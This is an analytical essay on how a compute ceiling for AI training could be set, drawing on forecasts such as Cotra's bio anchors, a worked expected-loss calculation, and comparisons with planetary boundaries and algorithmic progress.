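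Compute affects what a model can do, which affects how much harm it might cause, but both links are loose. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but does far better on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. He also cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 percent of its abilities and needed 3 percent of the compute.

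*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy and argues that regulators should not use it to "define conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead", as a ceiling would. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) argues that compute is currently the best available measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, but also warns against relying on it alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, adds that a compute limit can miss a small harmful model and catch a large harmless one. It notes that aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of past failures, which AI regulators lack.

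Compute looks like a better variable compared with the framework's weaker ones. Estimates of the world's water consumption differ by a factor of more than two, and there is no agreed period for averaging extinction rates. A compute ceiling is more like the limit on phosphorus fertiliser, which acts on a human pressure several steps before the harm. The weaker the links between that pressure and the harm, the wider the zone of uncertainty has to be.

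### How wide the zone is

The best-known published estimates are of the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They are only a stand-in for the danger point, because such a system might be safe and a weaker one might already help someone make a pathogen. They are also several years old.

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out six ways to count the computation that produced the human brain, or that training a machine of similar power would need, and gave each a probability, shown below as its weight. Three of them concern a neural network that does somewhat more computation per second than a brain, and differ in how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour helped. The medians come from Epoch AI's summary of her work and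 assume the training methods of 2020.

| What the estimate counts | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
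| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, a factor of about ten trillion, while the 2009 zone of uncertainty for carbon dioxide, from 350 to 550 ppm, spans a factor of 1.6.

A limit at the lower end depends almost entirely on the first row. Half of that row's 5 percent lies below 10^28 FLOP, so a limit with a 2.5 percent chance of being too high would be 10^28 or lower. Its exact position depends on an adjustment by Cotra, who treated anything below 10^23 FLOP as practically impossible and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained such a model and profited from it. The adjustment removed about 30 percent of the first row's probability and very little from most other rows, so it affects a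 limit at the lower end much more than it affects the median.

In 2023 Epoch AI took another route, the Direct Approach. The better a language model predicts text, the longer a judge has to read before telling its writing from an expert's. Developers know roughly how prediction improves with compute, so one can choose a length of text, such as a scientific paper, and estimate the compute at which a model's writing would pass for an expert's over that length. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* took two of its main inputs from polls of Epoch AI's staff. One was the length of text, with an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). The other was how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one, with a median of 53.

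Epoch AI's researchers treated the result as a soft upper bound, since people might find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human writing. They therefore moved every value two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, so that 10^32 became 10^30. In August 2023 they also fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations. Such an error barely affects the median, but it can matter a lot for a limit set at the lower end of the range, which depends on those simulations.

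Others placed the zone elsewhere. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an early sketch of the same approach, gives a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* thought Epoch's distribution was far too high because training by imitation seemed so inefficient. Epoch's model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that forecasters in a tournament on existential risk put the chance below 20 percent by 2070.

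In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra went wrong mainly on algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but later data suggested about 200 percent. He thought her estimates of the compute needed had held up well, since the high and low ones roughly cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong. The reply matters more for a ceiling, because dropping the highest and lowest estimates leaves the forecast date nearly unchanged but sharply raises a limit set at the lower end.

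The zone also shifts after publication as training methods change. If training became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2026, the 10^28 FLOP in the first row of Cotra's table would now be about 10^25. At ten times a year, it would be 10^22. Companies have trained models with far more compute than either figure, so if none of those models counts as transformative, that row was too low.

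### A worked ceiling

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has evidence for them. Suppose experts think the danger point is most likely near 10^27 FLOP, and their uncertainty about the exponent follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They would then see about a two-in-three chance that the danger point lies between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

Let c be the exponent of the ceiling, v the value of raising it by one order of magnitude, and L the loss from crossing the danger point. The height of the bell curve at c, written f(c), is the extra chance of crossing for each further order of magnitude. As with the lake whose threshold followed a bell curve, it pays to raise the ceiling until the expected loss from going further equals the gain:

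v = L × f(c)

Two points on the curve satisfy this, and the lower one is the best ceiling. Suppose one order of magnitude is worth a tenth of the loss, so v/L is 0.1. The curve first reaches a height of 0.1 at 25.3, so the ceiling is 10^25.3, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chance that danger starts below it is 5 percent. The table shows other values of v/L and repeats the calculation with a standard deviation of 2, for experts who are less sure.

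| v/L | Ceiling, deviation 1 | Risk accepted | Ceiling, deviation 2 | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^25.3 | 5% | 10^24.6 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 10^24.3 | 0.3% | 10^22.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 10^23.5 | 0.03% | 10^20.5 | 0.06% |

If a government judges the loss to be ten times worse, its ceiling falls by a factor of about 11, from 10^25.3 to 10^24.3. Doubling the curve's standard deviation lowers the 10^25.3 ceiling about fivefold and the 10^24.3 ceiling about 150-fold. A more cautious government's ceiling therefore depends more on how sure the experts are, and the standard deviation is the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

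The same calculation can be run in reverse to find how bad a loss a given ceiling implies. On this curve, a ceiling of 10^24 is the best choice if the loss is about 225 times as bad as forgoing one order of magnitude of compute, and it leaves about a one in 740 risk of crossing the threshold. A ceiling of 10^27 leaves an even chance of crossing, and fits a loss only two and a half times as large as the gain. These are not MIRI's and Aguirre's real valuations, since they presumably have different curves in mind and Aguirre wanted other laws to provide part of the protection. But if both published a curve and a ratio of loss to gain, readers could see whether they disagree about the risk at each level of compute or about how bad the loss would be relative to the gain.

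*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the numbers in eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of the six worked ceilings fall in that range, but the overlap is not evidence for those ceilings, because the centre of the curve was an assumption. Moving it from 10^27 to 10^29 would raise every ceiling in the table a hundredfold.

### Four ways to define the lower end

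A regulator who doesn't trust the sum can still use a rule of thumb for the safe end of the zone. The boundaries already contain something close to four of them:

| Rule for the lower end | Closest planetary case | Ceiling for AI, deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate divided by 100 | Ocean acidification | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 5th percentile of expert opinion | Lowest estimates of climate tipping points | 10^25.4 | 10^23.7 |
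| Largest model with a safe record | Fresh water since 2023 | 10^26.7 | 10^26.7 |
| Zero until assessed | Synthetic substances | no fixed number | no fixed number |

**A margin below an estimated threshold.** Toxicologists often divide the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals by 100. This works when the starting figure is reasonably good, as it was for the ocean, because chemists know when a shell dissolves. Applied to AI, a factor of 100 gives a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP if the central estimate is 10^27. If the estimate comes from Cotra's most heavily weighted row, the ceiling is 3 × 10^32, far more than any company could use. A fixed margin also stays the same when experts become less certain, as the last column shows. MIRI's ceiling is also set by a margin below an estimated threshold. Scher and colleagues write that it lies below the level at which they expect danger and leaves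 "a buffer against algorithmic progress", but they don't say how large the margin is.

Setting the ceiling at a low percentile of expert opinion responds to uncertainty and makes the accepted risk public, but the result depends on how the regulator combines the experts' estimates. Suppose half of a panel puts the danger point near 10^25 and the other half near 10^31, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the exponent. Averaging the two central exponents and keeping the standard deviation of 1 gives a 5th percentile of 10^26.4. Pooling the probabilities gives 10^23.7, more than 400 times lower. Pooling is sounder here, because averaging gives a central estimate of 10^28, which nobody on the panel believes. But pooling gives great influence to whoever chooses the panel, since adding a few pessimists lowers the 5th percentile a lot.

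A ceiling at the largest scale with a safe record would be about 10^26.7 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. The bell curve gives a 38 percent chance that danger starts below that scale. If any danger would certainly have shown up by now, the safe record rules out that possibility, and 10^26.7 FLOP becomes the best ceiling for all three values of v/L in the example. Doubling the compute would then carry about a one in five chance of crossing into danger. If danger had only an even chance of showing up by now, the 38 percent falls to 24 percent, and the ceiling should be below 10^26.7 FLOP.

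A compute record also becomes outdated as methods improve. A run the size of Grok 4's would produce a more capable model today, so the safe figure has to shrink over time. And if the ceiling is set at the record, nobody can gather evidence for a higher one without breaking it. Without a ceiling, the evidence will accumulate quickly, since Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

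**Zero until assessed.** A literal limit of zero would ban all training, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A workable version lets developers increase compute in steps. They might begin at 10^24 FLOP and triple the compute each time an assessor finds the last model safe. Reaching 10^27 would take six or seven steps, or more than three years if each assessment took six months. If there is a danger point, the developer crosses it at a known step and by at most a factor of three, which is much better than jumping far past it. But the dangerous model would then exist, so the developer has to keep each new model contained throughout its tests. The tests could also miss an unexpected danger, as tests of CFCs for toxicity and flammability missed the damage to the ozone layer.

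A regulator could combine these rules by setting the starting ceiling at a low percentile and raising it only in assessed steps. Starting at a low percentile protects against the dangers experts can imagine, while assessing each step produces evidence they don't yet have.

### A ceiling that has to keep falling

Scientists revise a planetary boundary mostly because they have learned more about a threshold that stays roughly where it was. The amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous, however, falls over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a ceiling has to fall ninefold in two years to give the same protection. If they fall sixteenfold a year, it has to fall 256-fold over the same period.

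Estimates of the pace vary even more than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six times, with a range from one, meaning no progress, to fifty. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three times from the falling price of running models, which is only indirect evidence about training. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how it combines the data. It forecasts about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. Ho's best guess is ten times, with a range of 2 to 50, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

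Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had. Small developers can do this partly by training on the output of larger models. A commenter on MIRI's full post accepted something like its lower figures for benchmark scores but thought they overstated catch-up progress. Nobody can copy a dangerous model until somebody has trained one, so the slower figures fit the first dangerous model better, while the faster ones are a better guide to how soon others could follow.

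This is what each pace would do to the worked ceiling of 10^25.3:

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Fall over two years | Ceiling after two years, FLOP | Years until the ceiling reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 2.4 × 10^24 | 7.0 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 2.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 |
| 16-fold | 256-fold | 8.5 × 10^22 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 6.0 × 10^21 | 1.9 |

Sixteen H100 chips can complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in a week, and inspectors would struggle to find every group of that size. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling compute.

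Uncertainty about the pace of progress lowers the best ceiling further. If the pace lies in Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year and stays constant for two years, the centre of the bell curve drops from 10^27 to 10^25 and its standard deviation grows from 1 to about 1.5. The best ceiling then falls 260-fold at a v/L of 0.1 and about 1,200-fold at 0.01, although the expected progress is only 100-fold. A treaty that lowers its ceiling only as fast as the average estimate falls would become less safe every year.

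A regulator can replace part of the forecast with measurement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the ceiling whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP matched one that had needed 10^25, the ceiling would fall to a fifth of its previous level. Under this rule, the ceiling would fall only after somebody had shown the gain, and developers can train models to do well on the tests. The rule also requires authority to act quickly, which MIRI's draft would give the director of its technical body for only thirty days at a time.

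A ceiling may also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared LSTMs, an older type of language model, with the Transformers that replaced them. The Transformers' advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, it would exceed 20,000-fold, though Ho calls that extrapolation "heroic". If gains do grow with scale, then part of the apparent improvement in methods comes from larger training runs, and the danger point would fall more slowly if runs stopped growing.

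The opposing evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogues innovations in AI training and counts how many researchers could still have made under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, because so many of the innovations needed little compute. However, the compute required is growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation, excluding those that need hardly any compute, will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI systems may take over research on algorithms relatively early, which could speed it up. A ceiling with no restriction on that research would probably have to be lowered often. MIRI's draft restricts the research for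 this reason, which makes the treaty much more intrusive.

### No Holocene to return to

*Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) describes planetary boundaries as a guide to keeping the Earth in a state like the Holocene. AI regulators have only a few years of experience with large models, and conditions changed throughout. The only level they know is certainly safe from AI is no AI at all. The limit on synthetic substances has the same starting point, since their Holocene level was also zero, but this doesn't help regulators decide how far above zero they can safely go.

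The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, a project with the research organisation Theia Finance Labs, takes its baseline from society instead, starting from what societies need to function, such as trust, working institutions and broad participation in the economy. It draws each boundary at the point where the instability that AI causes starts to outweigh its benefits to society. The first version has 45 boundaries in nine categories, from shared facts and political stability to mental health and energy use, which together define a safe operating space for society's use of AI.

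None of the 45 has a number yet. In the launch report of March 2026, Thomä and Caldecott compare the two cases in a diagram, with "1.5°C" on the carbon side and question marks on the silicon side. They write that nobody knows at what level the total costs outweigh the benefits, but they argue against waiting because some of the damage might be irreversible.

The group sees AI thresholds as crucially different from planetary boundaries because they move. Regulation, education and strong institutions let a society absorb more AI, and weaker safeguards let it absorb less. This somewhat overstates the contrast. The group offers 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming as examples of clear physical thresholds, but governments chose those figures, and clearing forest has lowered the temperature at which the Amazon may tip. AI thresholds differ mainly in how fast they can move and how much control people have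 over them. For example, people can fix the software flaws that an AI model might exploit, but they can't make an ice sheet more heat-resistant.

The same applies to a compute ceiling. Better defences raise the danger point, and better training methods lower it. If defences raised it ninefold over two years and training methods lowered it ninefold over the same period, the ceiling could stay where it was. Governments have some influence over both defences and training methods.

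*Silicon Boundaries* also departs from Rockström's rule by counting benefits. It places limits where harms begin to outweigh benefits, and it treats falling below the safe space as a failure too, because people then miss out on AI's potential benefits. Thomä and Caldecott suggest that a society might limit personal use of computing while expanding its use in health care. A ceiling in FLOP would limit both uses alike. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also draws on the planetary boundaries, through the Doughnut, a diagram that adds a minimum standard of living to them. In its scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, worsens employment, equality and social cohesion, and increases carbon dioxide emissions. Neither scheme produces a ceiling on training, but both show AI's gains alongside its harms.

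### What a low ceiling would give up

Those gains are v in the formula, and people who oppose a low ceiling think v is enormous. Ho reports that some expect automated AI research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or eliminate most cancers. Thomä and Caldecott cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that $2.9 trillion will be spent on data centres from 2025 to 2028, and some of that investment could lose its value if governments restricted compute.

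Suppose, in the worked example, that the loss is all of the world's income, permanently. If each tenfold increase in compute would permanently add 10 percent to that income, v/L is 0.1 and the best ceiling is 10^25.3. If it would add 1 percent, the best ceiling is 10^24.3. If it would add more than 40 percent, the formula gives no ceiling, because the bell curve never rises above 0.4 and the gain exceeds the expected loss at every step. Someone who expects gains that large can therefore accept the method and still reject any limit.

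There are good reasons to doubt that last result. The formula treats doubling income as a gain as large as the loss of all of it, but hardly anyone would bet everything they have on a coin toss to double it. The formula also assumes that people keep the gains from AI after the disaster. If the loss includes human lives and future generations, it is far larger than the world's income, so v/L is much smaller. A company would bear little of the loss, so it would prefer too high a ceiling even if it used the same bell curve as everyone else.

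Supporters of a ceiling also reply that the benefits would only arrive later. At a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a developer under a fixed ceiling could train in about two years what takes ten times the ceiling today. This is true of a fixed ceiling, but the same progress also brings the danger under it. A ceiling meant to keep people safe therefore has to fall, and the abilities people can reach then stay where they were. Such a ceiling does more than delay the benefits, unless better safeguards allow governments to raise it.

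Two other replies are stronger. A ceiling on training still lets people use existing models, and businesses may take years to put those to full use. Many specialised scientific models also need relatively little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10^24 FLOP to train. A ceiling of that size mainly rules out larger general-purpose models, which are also what people worried about superintelligence fear most.

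The remaining argument is that a government can raise a ceiling that proves too low but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a strong reason to start low, but a ceiling that is too low can also do harm that raising it later won't undo, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that a larger model would have helped to find. The argument also depends on governments raising the ceiling once the evidence allows it. Under MIRI's draft, both the United States and China would have to agree, and either might refuse if it thought the other would gain more from larger models.
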